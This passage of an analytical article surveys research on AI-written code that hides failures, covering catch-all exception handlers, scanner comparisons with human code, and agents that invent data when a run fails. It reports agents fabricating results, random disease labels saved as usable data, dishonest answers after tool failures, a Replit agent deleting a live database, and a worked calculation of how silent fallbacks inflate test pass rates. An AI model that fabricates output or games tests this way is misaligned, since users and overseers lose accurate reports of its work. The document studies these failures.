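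Armstrong found the same problem in human-written code. Erlang's early dictionary library had one lookup function, which programmers used for three purposes: to retrieve an entry that had to be there, to search for one that might be, and to test whether one existed. A missing entry was a bug in the first case and a normal result in the others. A reader had to work out from the surrounding code which one the programmer meant, so Armstrong proposed a separate function for each purpose.

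A language model has to make such inferences about projects it has just encountered, and it can default to what is usual in other projects. In nanochat, Karpathy had written a custom routine to synchronise eight graphics processors, but the models kept trying to use the standard component instead.

Tao and colleagues measured how much the missing context matters. They asked GPT-4o to write replacements for 100 handlers from four Android projects, each with tests that trigger the exception. When the model saw only the isolated code, its handlers passed in 13% of cases. The rate was 29% with CatchAll, a system that also gave the model the chain of function calls around the code, a record of which exceptions particular library calls often raise, and patterns from similar handlers. The rate fell to 23% without the call chain and to 9% without the record of exceptions. In one case from the WordPress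 app, the exception arose at the end of a chain of four functions across three files. Given only the snippet, the model wrote a catch-all handler that printed the error.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current coding agents can open the other files themselves, so the gap may be narrower now. The experiment also doesn't test the harder decision of whether to catch an exception at all, because every case came from a place where a developer had already written a handler. A handler that passes may still hide the failure from its caller. For example, the sample pattern in CatchAll's instructions to the model logs the exception and then assigns a default value.

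More context won't settle every case, because the project doesn't always contain the answer. Armstrong observes that specifications rarely state what a program should do about a particular error. An agent could read every file in the shop's code and find nothing about whether to sell at an hour-old price. In that case, it can ask the user or let the exception through so that a programmer can decide.

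## How often AI-written code mishandles errors

Karpathy complained that language models catch too many exceptions. Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code has too much error handling or too little. In the most direct comparison, about 28% of files from coding agents failed an exception-handling check, against 19% of similar files written by people. Other researchers found that AI-written code leaves out checks that human programmers include, and one group found poor exception handling more typical of human code. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers count any *try* block as a good sign, while others count a broad one as a fault.

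### Fifteen checks for hidden failure

The 28% figure comes from Parris, whose AIRA scanner looks for code that hides failures. The scanner applies fixed rules to source code without running it, so it always gives the same result for the same code. It covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. Of its 15 checks, 13 are automatic and two need a human reviewer.

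| Check | What it looks for | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Success integrity | Success reported after a critical failure | High |
| Audit integrity | Audit records or evidence lost silently | High |
| Broad exception suppression | Swallowed or neutralised exceptions | Varies |
| Distributed fallback | Fallbacks scattered through the code | Low |
| Bypass paths | Flags or overrides that disable safeguards | High |
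| Ambiguous return values | None used for both "absent" and "failed" | Medium |
| Parallel logic drift | Separate code paths with inconsistent behaviour | Human review |
| Unsupervised background tasks | Background work that nothing monitors | Medium |
| Environment-dependent safety | Safety rules relaxed in development or trial copies | High |
| Startup integrity | Startup code that catches a failure and continues | High |
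| Deterministic reasoning drift | Decisions that can differ from run to run | High |
| Source-to-output lineage | Outputs with no traceable origin | Human review |
| Confidence misrepresentation | Degraded output presented without a warning | Medium |
| Test coverage asymmetry | Fewer tests for failures than for normal operation | Varies |
| Retry drift | Repeated writes with no protection against duplicates | High |

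The scanner assigned the severities in the table during an audit of six business systems built with AI tools, where Parris had first noticed the pattern. The audit produced 4,120 findings in 1,643 files. Exception suppression was the largest group, with 1,239 findings. The audit included no human-written systems for comparison, so it can't show whether AI tools made the problem worse.

The longer version of *get_price* would probably count as exception suppression. The fallback check covers a wider habit of scattering fallbacks through a program. The scanner rated all findings from that check as low severity and ambiguous return values as medium, so a comparison of high-severity findings leaves out some forms of hidden failure.

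### AI-attributed files and human-written files

Parris next ran a pilot with 300 files from coding agents and 300 from people, divided equally among the three languages. The agents' files came from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Parris took files only from requests that the project's maintainers had merged. The human files came from projects whose latest commit was before January 2022 and that didn't mention AI tools.

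The scanner reported 80 high-severity findings in the agents' files (0.267 per file) and 61 in the human files (0.203 per file). Across all severities, the human files had more findings, 279 to 252. High-severity counts varied by language. The agents' files had about three times as many as the human files in JavaScript, the two groups were nearly equal in Python, and the human files had about twice as many in TypeScript. One human-written TypeScript file accounted for 22 of that group's 32 high-severity findings. Excluding it lowers the human rate from 0.32 per file to 0.10, below the agents' 0.15. The human TypeScript files came from only six projects, so a single file could reverse the result.

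For a larger comparison, Parris rebuilt the human group from GitHub pull requests, using filters to exclude work attributed to AI. A program matched human files to agents' files by language and size, taking at most four human files from any project, which gave 955 files in each group. The agents' files had 415 high-severity findings and the human files had 231, a ratio of 1.80. The agents' files now had more such findings in every language.

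| Language | High-severity findings per AI-attributed file | Per human file | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| All three | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |

Medium-severity findings differed less, at 716 against 617, and low-severity findings hardly at all, at 65 against 66.

Of the six checks Parris reports separately, exception handling had the widest gap, with 263 failures in the agents' files and 185 in the human ones. If each failure stands for one file, as the scanner's pass-or-fail output suggests, 28% of the agents' files and 19% of the human files failed, so the problem is far from unique to AI. The ratio is then about 1.4, lower than the headline 1.80, which rises when one file contains many findings.

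Agents' files did not generally fail more often on the other checks. They failed more often on environment-dependent safety (23 against 13), but human files failed more often on background tasks (96 against 80). Three checks were almost tied: confidence misrepresentation (43 against 45), ambiguous return values (30 against 32) and fallback control (33 against 35). Parris argues that a scanner biased against AI-written code would have found more faults in agents' files on every check.

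The tie on fallback control is some evidence against the idea that AI tools are especially prone to silent fallbacks. It doesn't refute the idea, because a handler that catches everything and returns 0 probably counts under exception handling. The data support the narrower claim that agents' files suppress exceptions more often. The six checks don't include false reports of success or failed startups, so the comparison doesn't show how the groups differ on those.

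### Limits of the file comparison

Parris worked alone and designed the checks to test a personal hypothesis that training rewards code that avoids visible crashes. The scanner applied the same rules to both groups, and it is public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. But Parris expected a difference and also decided which patterns to rate as high severity. Parris describes those ratings as heuristic and warns that a flagged pattern may be correct in its context. For example, the scanner could flag code that catches an error and removes a shop's recommendations panel from the page, even if the shop's owners asked for that behaviour.

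The comparison is also observational. Parris matched files by language and size but not by purpose. Code that contacts a supplier over a network needs exception handlers, while code that formats a date may need none. If developers give agents more of the network code, agents' files will contain more handlers, and more bad ones, even if people would have written the same code equally badly.

Authorship is also uncertain. An agent's pull request may change ten lines of a file that people wrote, and the scanner can't determine who wrote the line it flags. Some files classified as human-written may contain unlabelled AI-written code. Both kinds of mixing would tend to make the groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than the measured one.

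The agents' files came from 135 projects, about seven files each, and the human files from 279. A few projects with careless habits could therefore affect the AI results more than the human ones. I put more weight on the agreement between the three languages than on the exact ratio.

### Poor exception handling in human code

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They took 285,249 Python and 221,795 Java functions from an existing dataset that paired human code from public projects with versions ChatGPT wrote in 2023 from each function's description. They then had DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder write each function from its description and opening line, and used standard analysis tools to search all the versions for defects.

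Catching an overly general exception was one of the five most common defects in the human Java code, with 9,749 cases. In the human Python code, the top five included raising a new exception in a handler without naming the original one as its cause, with 10,108 cases. Neither defect appeared in the top five for any model. Cotroneo and colleagues treat improper exception handling and tangled control flow as symptoms of mature human codebases.

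The Python defect, losing the cause of an exception, is fairly mild because the caller still receives an exception. The top-five lists are also weaker evidence than they seem. Qwen's fifth most common Python defect had about 31,000 cases, so Qwen could have lost the cause three times as often as people did, and the defect would still not have made its top five.

The Java lists are more informative. Catching general exceptions was not among ChatGPT's five most common Java defects, and the fifth had about 7,000 cases, so ChatGPT must have done it less often than people, who did it 9,749 times. But ChatGPT's functions averaged 9 lines against 14 for the human ones, so its rate per line could have matched or exceeded the human rate. DeepSeek-Coder's list includes about 14,000 cases of printing an exception's stack trace, which is more than the human count for catching general exceptions. A handler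 that prints the trace and carries on suppresses the exception by SEI's standard, but the analysis tool flags the printing whatever the code does next, so the 14,000 may include handlers that don't suppress the exception.

A security scanner found 13,157 places in the human-written Python code that failed to check properly for unusual conditions, compared with 1,539 in ChatGPT's code and 8,214 in Qwen's. Cotroneo and colleagues take this as a sign that human programmers often leave out exception handling. The human-written code therefore had some handlers that were too broad and some places with no handling at all.

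A year later, the same researchers extended the work in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), which kept the Python and Java defect counts and added 280,518 C functions. C has no exceptions, so a caller has to check the return value for an error. DeepSeek-Coder's C code failed to do this 17,010 times. It had 22,698 checking defects in total, compared with between 4,360 and 7,583 each for people and the other two models.

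AI-written functions were also about half as long as human ones, averaging 6.6 lines against 12.8 in Python and 11.4 against 26.4 in C. Improta and colleagues attribute the difference to behaviour the models left out, including error handling, edge cases and parameter checks. They infer this from size and branching, and did not test whether either version worked. Human authors also knew the project and perhaps its past outages, while the models had little more than a short description to work from.

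Newer models may not do this. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 600 tasks chosen from those the older models had done badly on. Its functions were on average 99% as long as the human-written ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The analysis tools found 933 defects in its code and 947 in the human code. The results don't report exception handling separately, so it's unclear whether the extra lines contain useful checks or needless handlers.

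### Missing checks

In *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models to write 230 Java functions from real projects and compared the results with the originals. The human functions checked about 2.0 conditions each before acting, for instance whether a quantity was above zero, while the models' functions checked between 1.4 and 1.8. On average, Li and colleagues rated 43.1% of the generated functions that compiled as less robust than the human version, 42.9% as equal and 14.1% as more robust.

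Their rating depends on a formula, the relative robustness index. If *A* is the set of conditions in the model's function and *B* the set in the original, the index is

(|*A* ∩ *B*| + α|*A* \ *B*|) / |*B*| − 1

The first term counts conditions that both functions share, and the second counts those that only the model wrote. Li and colleagues set α to 1, so the two terms add up to all the conditions in *A*, and the index reduces to |*A*| / |*B*| − 1. A function is therefore "less robust" if it has fewer conditions than the original, whatever those conditions test. Loop conditions count, and adding a pointless check improves the score.

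In one experiment, the researchers raised the probability that a model would write the word *if* at certain points. The smaller Qwen model's average rose from 1.97 conditions per function to 5.40, well above the human average of 2.03, but the share of tasks on which it passed every test fell from 39.1% to 37.0%.

Li and colleagues' manual inspection is better evidence. They read 400 functions that had lost points on the index and compared each with the original. About 90% of the problems they found were missing conditions, most often a null check, which tests whether a value exists. About 70% of the problems were at the function's first line, where a programmer would normally reject bad input.

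The same functions provide little evidence about exception handlers, which appeared in 1% to 3% of the models' code and 2% to 3% of the originals. Each model had 153 to 172 functions that compiled, so 3% is about five functions. A missing null check also tends to fail visibly, because Java raises an exception when code tries to use an object that isn't there.

*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) found little error handling in 450 short Python scripts that three models wrote for construction safety, such as calculators for trenches and scaffolds. Error handling appeared in 3.3% of GPT-4o-Mini's scripts, 21.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 23.3% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Another model graded the scripts, and two software developers who graded a sample of 90 agreed closely with it.

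Uddin had no human-written scripts for comparison, so it's unclear whether 23.3% is low for this sort of tool. The models were also instructed to take no user input and to write realistic values into the script wherever information was missing. A script whose values are all fixed in advance has less need for error handling. The grading rubric gave credit for the presence of *try* and *except* blocks, so by that standard the longer *get_price* has error handling and the short one has none.

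Uddin also reports that 45.3% of the scripts that ran applied the safety rules incorrectly, for example by using the wrong safety factor. Uddin calls this the "silent failure rate", but these calculation errors don't necessarily involve hidden exceptions.

In *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), Nogueira, Vieira and Campos examined 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed. Seven models had written the programs to solve programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Many of the programs, including some by commercial models such as GPT-4.1-mini, lacked basic input validation or protection against memory errors. However, contest problems usually guarantee the form of their input, so a program can be correct without validating it.

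The sample also excludes swallowed exceptions almost by definition, because it contains only crashes, and a program that catches every error and prints 0 doesn't crash. Nogueira and colleagues deliberately left out wrong outputs because classifying them requires judging what the program was meant to do. Their data can therefore reveal when code has too few checks, but not when it has too many handlers.

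This difficulty affects more than one dataset. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 126 studies in a search they later extended to June 2026. The studies reported functional and stability bugs most often. Researchers who find bugs by running tests will miss a swallowed exception unless a test makes the operation fail.

### Too few checks and too many handlers

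The two complaints can both be true of a single function. This one works out the cost of several units of a product:

```python
def line_total(product_id, quantity):
    try:
        price = supplier.fetch(product_id)["price"]
        return price * quantity
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

It contains no checks, so Li and colleagues' method would give it a low count. It also catches every exception, so Parris's scanner would probably flag it.

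The handler hides some of the missing checks. If the product ID is empty, the call to the supplier fails and the customer pays nothing, whereas a check would have rejected the request. Other bad input raises no exception inside the function, so the handler never runs. If the quantity is −3, the function returns a negative total. If the supplier sends the price as the text "12.50" and the customer wants three, Python repeats the text and the function returns "12.5012.5012.50".

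Writing a check or choosing a default requires knowledge of the project. A negative quantity, for example, could be a mistake or a shop's way of recording a return. A catch-all handler can be wrapped around any code without that knowledge, so a model that sees only part of a project can always add one, as GPT-4o did in Tao and colleagues' experiment.

This explanation fits the results on both sides, but none of these studies tests it, and one finding is partial evidence against it. Li and colleagues found that where a check was missing, *if* was among the model's three most likely next words in 69% of cases, so the models were often close to starting a check. They might not have finished it with the right condition, though, given how little the extra *if* statements helped the smaller Qwen model.

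### Functions, files and the age of the models

The studies would treat a catch-all handler that returns 0 in quite different ways.

| Study | Code examined | Models | Treatment of a catch-all that returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parris | Files from real projects | Agents in a dataset published in 2025 | Probably a fault |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Single functions | 2023–24 | A fault, at least in Java |
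| Improta and colleagues | Single functions | 2023–25, and one from May 2026 | A fault, at least in Java |
| Li and colleagues | Single functions, written with some project context | 2024 | Exception handling present |
| Uddin | Standalone scripts | 2024–25 | Error handling present |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Standalone contest programs | 2024–25 | Absent from the sample unless the program fails elsewhere |

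The size of the code matters as much as the scoring. Most short functions calculate something or rearrange data, so they rarely need to catch exceptions. Exception handlers are mostly found where a program opens files, queries databases or contacts other services. Parris's pilot used files of 100 to 2,000 lines, which are much more likely to include such code than a nine-line function. An agent may also add a handler to get rid of a traceback, whereas a model that writes one function in a single attempt gets no traceback.

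The age of the models may also explain some of the disagreement. The evidence for missing checks comes mainly from small or older models that wrote short functions. Karpathy's complaint about excessive handlers concerned coding agents in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes functions nearly as long as those people write. Models may have moved from too little error handling to too much as they improved. That is a guess, because none of these researchers counted handlers on the same tasks across several generations of models.

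Pull requests from AI agents are the closest thing to production code in this evidence. Parris cites a 2026 analysis of test failures in AI-written pull requests, in which 62.6% of failures occurred while the program ran and 37.4% when it was compiled. The most common kind was a failed assertion, where a test receives a different result from the one it expects. Parris considers this consistent with code that keeps going after an error. But an assertion also fails when a function miscalculates, so this finding doesn't separate hidden failures from ordinary mistakes.

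## When agents replace missing data with invented data

Most of the exception handlers that researchers count guard against failures that may never happen, but a coding agent can also meet an actual failure while it is working. For example, a file is missing, a table lacks a column, or a supplier's service requires a key that nobody has provided. When the run fails, the agent edits the code and tries again. No edit can supply the missing data, so the agent should stop or ask the user, but it can instead keep editing until the program produces output in the right format.

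Suppose the shop's agent has no key for the supplier's service. This version of *get_price* gets rid of the error:

```python
def get_price(product_id):
    random.seed(product_id)
    return round(random.uniform(5, 50), 2)
```

The function never contacts the supplier. It generates a random price seeded with the product ID, so each product shows the same believable price every time the customer reloads the page.

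### From a failed run to plausible output

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents could reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers from scratch. In several tasks, the agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge. Instead of fixing the cause, it filled the output files using simplified formulas, fixed values or hand-fitted curves. In one task, the plotting scripts did not use the simulation and relied on decay formulas with hard-coded constants. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude, but the files had the required format.

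The instructions explicitly forbade hardcoded outputs. Qiu and colleagues do not report how often their agents fabricated results, and many of the wrong results came from ordinary mistakes, such as a missing factor in a formula.

In January 2026, Columbia University's DAPLab described failures in more than 15 web applications that its researchers had built with five coding tools, including Cursor and Replit. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, which range from misplaced buttons and wrong discount rules to security holes and duplicated code. One example, from the pattern for outside services, is a journal app with a button that summarises the day's entry. The agent used a placeholder key instead of asking for a real one, so the call failed and the user got a fixed sentence that began "Today was a good day". In the error-handling example, a similar button fails and the page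 stays on "Generating…" while the error goes to a console that most users never open. The user might mistake the fixed sentence for a real summary, whereas a stuck page at least suggests a fault. DAPLab tested the tools as of November 2025 and did not measure how often each pattern occurred.

The best-known complaint came from Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. In July 2025, he said that Replit's agent had filled a database with people who did not exist. Jensen had asked for test products, but Lemkin said he had repeatedly ruled out fake data. This is one user's account of one project, and people remember it mainly because the agent also deleted a live database, which is a different fault.

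### Random disease labels in a genomics dataset

Liu, Li and Wang (2025) document a clearer case in their own system, GenoMAS, a team of language-model agents that searches public datasets for genes linked to a disease or other trait. Each dataset contains measurements of gene activity and a description of every sample. One agent reads the descriptions and labels each sample 1 if it came from someone with the disease and 0 if it didn't. Another then runs a regression to find genes whose activity is associated with the label.

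In a dataset for atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, the fields that the agent had parsed contained only a technical remark about cell-line RNA. It could not tell which samples came from patients. In outline, it wrote this:

```python
cases = random.sample(samples, int(0.4 * len(samples)))
for s in samples:
    disease[s] = 1 if s in cases else 0
    age[s] = random.randint(40, 80)
    gender[s] = random.randint(0, 1)
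```

The code assigned 40% of the samples to the disease group at random and made up everyone's age and gender. The gene measurements in the same table were real. GenoMAS then ran its distribution check, which looks for labels that fall almost entirely into one group. The 40/60 split passed, so the system saved the table as usable. GenoMAS also has an agent that reviews code and another that advises on biology, but neither stopped the table from being saved.

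An analysis run on random labels can still produce findings. If a researcher tested 20,000 genes one at a time at the usual 5% threshold, about 1,000 would appear linked to the disease by chance. GenoMAS selects genes jointly, so it would select a different number, but those genes would be just as meaningless.

Liu and colleagues saw this fallback in two of the 913 datasets in a benchmark. They found both while reading runs with doubtful labels, so there may be others. The same system often handled missing labels properly. For example, when a stroke dataset didn't record which patients had had a stroke, the agent marked the trait as unavailable and ended the task.

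In other cases, the agent used real data that meant something else. When it was asked for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease labels, it received a dataset of coeliac patients and used a measure of intestinal damage as the label for the brain disorder. In a hypertension dataset where every patient had the condition, it labelled the 24 samples with well-controlled blood pressure as healthy. Both sets of labels came from real columns, so they would pass an audit that only checked whether they had a source in the data.

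### When disclosure is enough

The agent did disclose the random labels, noting for both datasets that "synthetic clinical data was generated for testing purposes only". GenoMAS prompts its agents to write such notes, sorted by severity, so that people can audit their work. Anyone who read this note first would know to discard the table.

But the note was separate from the table, and the table was marked as usable. A program that picks tables by that mark would pick this one, much as the checkout uses a price of 0 while the warning is in a log file. The note was also misleading, because the system had saved the table for a real analysis, not a test.

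Disclosure is enough if it reaches whoever uses the data, before they use it, in a form they can act on. "Sample data" printed across a draft chart meets that standard. For the disease labels, the equivalent would have been to mark the trait as unavailable, since random labels are useless in a regression even when they are disclosed. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion and propose a firm rule against synthetic labels.

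Even a warning attached to the value may not work if the next user is another agent. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records matched two or three conditions. They had rigged the catalogue service to return plausible but wrong counts, for instance by ignoring a condition. They then varied what happened when a consistency check caught the wrong count.

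| Treatment of the bad count | Wrong answers, average of seven open models |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warning attached | 70.1% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Count withheld | 1.7% |

After a warning, 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning but still gave the number. Allowing the agents to give no number helped much more, though individual models were still wrong in 0% to 59% of runs. These agents were passing on a bad count from a service and had not invented any data themselves. The GenoMAS agent that runs the regression would be in the same position if it received the random labels with a note attached.

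### A column that did not exist

In January 2026, Jamie Twiss reported in IEEE Spectrum on a small test of whether newer models are more prone to this kind of repair. Twiss gave nine versions of ChatGPT a Python program that tried to read a column missing from its table, and asked each version ten times for corrected code only. No correction could supply the missing column, so the most useful reply would expose the problem.

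GPT-4.1 usually returned code that printed the table's real columns, which would show the user that the expected one was missing. In all ten trials, GPT-5 used the row index (each row's number) in place of the missing column, so the program ran and produced numbers. The same repair to the shop's price list would give the product in row 7 a price of 7.

GPT-5 did this in all ten runs, which is fairly strong evidence about this one prompt. If it did this less than about 69% of the time, the probability of ten out of ten would be below 2.5%. The test is much weaker evidence about coding in general, because Twiss used a single prompt. The missing column was called "index_value", so the row index was a reasonable guess at what the programmer wanted. The instruction to return only code also removed the easiest way to report the problem, although GPT-4.1 still reported it in the code. Twiss suspects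 that training on users' acceptance of code is to blame, but did not test this.

Both models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on the models of late 2026. In a loosely related comparison, Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 1,384 genomics problems. Its code finished and saved a result for 12% of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4 and 99% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5. They scored the genes it found by F₁, which combines the share of reported genes that were correct with the share of correct genes that were reported, and gave failed runs a score of 0. The average was 8.5% for Sonnet 4 and 47.3% for Sonnet 5.

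Sonnet 5 did far better overall, but dividing each model's average score by its share of completed runs gives about 70% per completed run for Sonnet 4 and 48% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 4 may have completed only the easier problems, and a wrong list of genes does not necessarily mean the model invented data. Still, users of Sonnet 4 usually knew that it had failed, while users of Sonnet 5 almost always received a result and had to judge whether it was right.

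### Research papers with unsupported results

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found fabricated or invalidated results in 80% of cases, the most cited figure on fabrication by research agents. The benchmark has 201 machine-learning research tasks, but Chen and colleagues tested experiments on only ten. Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote and ran the code. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, the agent reported unverified results from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of the ten tasks. Chen and colleagues describe the agent producing results even when an experiment failed to run, a pattern Qiu and colleagues later saw in physics.

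A newer study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tested much stronger models. It gave nine agents 15 unsolved research problems, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories. The agents wrote 135 papers, and 114 failed an integrity check. Papers usually failed because the agent claimed work it had never done, the paper did not match its code, or the numbers contradicted the agent's own records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents passed on none.

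A paper failed if it broke any item on a long list, so the 84% failure rate is not the share of papers containing invented data. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, the model that came first. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another developer regrade 30 of the papers. It passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, but ranked the developers' agents in the same order.

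Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A minority had no source at all, and the checks for hardcoded values almost never failed. Most of these faults therefore resemble the coeliac measure in GenoMAS, or GPT-5's row index, more than the random disease labels. Misattributed numbers are also harder to catch, because a program that searched the files for each reported number would have accepted between 87% and 95% of them.

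The two benchmarks use different tasks and different definitions, so they don't show whether agents invent data less often than they did in 2025.

### Failures with and without an error message

An agent is much less likely to invent a value if the component that failed reports an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made every tool call fail. Some calls returned the status "error", while others returned "ok" with unusable contents. The main results cover 688 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

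| Tool's reply | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty | ok | 8.1% |
| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Out of date or value unavailable | ok | 18.6% |
| Value corrupted | ok | 23.3% |
| Value redacted | ok | 45.3% |

An answer counted as dishonest if it gave a value that the reply didn't support or refused for a made-up reason. Repeating a corrupted value as if it were the balance also counted, so the higher rates include answers in which the model invented nothing. Three other models showed broadly the same pattern. Only one of 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable, the kind of disclosure found in GenoMAS's notes. Adding one instruction, to state before answering whether the retrieval had worked, cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to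 0.9%.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a similar gap for six models over 1,920 trials. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% of trials where it returned a well-formed but wrong value. The second figure overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none.

The pattern also appears in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), which covers 1,306 answers from a flight-search agent in real use. Whenever the model invented a whole table of flights, the search had failed to deliver the real one. When the real table arrived, the model sometimes garbled it.

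This is another reason to prefer the short version of *get_price*. A shopping assistant that calls it during an outage gets an error and will probably report that the price is unavailable. The longer version returns 0 instead, so the assistant may well tell the customer that the product is free.

### When the service returns an empty answer

Sometimes the outside service hides the failure before the shop's code or the agent's code can. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service for finding people by job. A search for staff at the level "vp" in companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" returned none, and the service reported success both times. It did not recognise the longer term, but its reply was the same as the reply it would give if there were no vice presidents. When the researchers wrote the company size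 with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored that condition and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit.

To find out when this happens, they sent altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Each service publishes a machine-readable description that includes some rules software can enforce, such as a list of permitted values. All 111 requests that broke one of these rules returned an error. Of the 61 requests that broke rules written only in text for human readers, 44 failed silently.

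Public research services also have this problem. Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 of them, and 11 returned a success status with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one request. One returned count was 691 times too large.

Li, Guo and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer with these services, and 94 runs ended with an empty result. The model told the user that nothing matched in 41% of those runs and made up a figure in 12%. Most of the invented figures came from one model, which supplied eight, including an estimate that five to seven million engineers work at US companies. Another model sometimes answered with only the character 0. Most answers included some hedging, and when the service returned real records, the models didn't claim there were none. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform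 carried the requests, and they tested the agents on far fewer services than the 27 vendors.

An agent gets no exception in this situation, so its only clue is that the result looks suspicious. In 11 of the 94 runs, the agent tried another search term, but none of those runs recovered any records. Agents looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service filed those people under "it".

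## Why a silent fallback resembles gaming a test

An automated test can pass a function that failed, just as a search that returns nothing because of an unrecognised term looks like a search that worked. If *get_price* returns 0 during an outage and the test checks only that the result is a number, the test passes. A version that raises an exception fails the same test, even though it serves the shop better. Code that hides a failure can therefore score higher than code that reports it, and in this respect it resembles code written to game the test.

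### How much a default can gain

A small calculation gives the size of the advantage. Take one test at random from the set a function must pass, and call the code that runs after something goes wrong the failing path. Let *e* be the chance that the test reaches the failing path. Let *w* be the chance that a test which reaches it accepts the default value, and *x* the chance that it accepts a raised error. Then the two versions pass with these probabilities:

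Raising an error: (1 − *e*) + *ex*

Returning a default: (1 − *e*) + *ew*

The term 1 − *e* covers tests that never reach the failing path, and both versions pass those tests. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the fallback's gain, *e*(*w* − *x*).

Suppose one test in five reaches the failing path, and of those tests, half accept the default and a tenth accept an error. Code that raises an exception then passes a test with probability 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, while code with the fallback passes with probability 0.8 + 0.10 = 0.90. These figures are only illustrative, but some loosely written tests are enough to give the fallback an advantage of eight percentage points.

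The gain from the fallback grows with *e* and is never negative. If every test uses a mock supplier that always responds, *e* is 0 and the two versions score the same. If an agent has written *get_price* with the wrong field name, every call fails, so *e* is 1 and the gain rises to 40 points. The fallback therefore raises the score most while the code is still broken, which is also when the programmer most needs the traceback.

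### Tests that demand an error

The direction depends on whether *w* or *x* is larger. Here is how the two versions perform on three tests of *get_price*, all run while the supplier is down.

| The test requires | Returning 0 | Raising an exception | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Passes | Fails | Fallback |
| Exactly 12.50 | Fails | Fails | Neither |
| An exception | Fails | Passes | Raising |

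The first test might look like this:

```python
def test_price_is_a_number():
    price = get_price("A17")
    assert isinstance(price, (int, float))
```

The test's author probably had a working supplier in mind. But if the test contacts a trial copy of the supplier's service that is offline in one run out of five, it reaches the failing path by accident in those runs. Here *w* is 1 and *x* is 0, so the fallback gains the whole of *e*. The longer *get_price* passes every run, and the short one passes 80%. The test would also pass if the function priced every item in the catalogue at 0.

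A test that demands an error reverses the sign. In pytest, a common testing tool for Python, it takes a few lines:

```python
def test_outage():
    supplier.go_offline()
    with pytest.raises(SupplierUnavailable):
        get_price("A17")
```

The test passes only if the last line raises the named exception, so *w* is 0 and *x* is 1. A test suite doesn't need many such tests to make raising the error the better way to pass. In the worked example, if a share *d* of the tests that reach the failing path required an error, *w* would fall to 0.5(1 − *d*) and *x* would rise to *d* + 0.1(1 − *d*). *x* would exceed *w* once *d* was above two sevenths, or about 29%.

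A more plausible default is also likely to make *w* higher. For example, a test that requires a price above 0 rejects the longer *get_price* during an outage but would accept a version that returned an invented price of 9.99.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation covers one run of one test, but a coding agent usually gets several attempts. If the trial service fails at random and the agent can rerun the test, three tries raise the chance of at least one pass to 99.4% for raising and 99.9% for the fallback, so the fallback's advantage almost disappears. A wrong field name, however, fails every time until someone edits the code. The traceback from the short version then shows the agent what to correct, and the corrected function passes because it works. The fallback passes sooner, which removes the reason to look for the fault. If the agent cannot get the data, it cannot correct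 the function, and the fallback keeps its advantage however many times the agent tries.

The scoring rule also changes how much a function gains from the fallback. Suppose a function faces ten independent tests with the probabilities above. If the reward is the pass rate, the average scores are still 0.82 for raising and 0.90 for the fallback. If the reward requires passing all ten tests, the function earns it about 14% of the time by raising and 35% with the fallback. Partial credit therefore weakens the incentive to use the fallback in this example. Real tests are seldom independent, though, and if one outage hits all ten at once, the all-or-nothing figures move back towards 82% and 90%.

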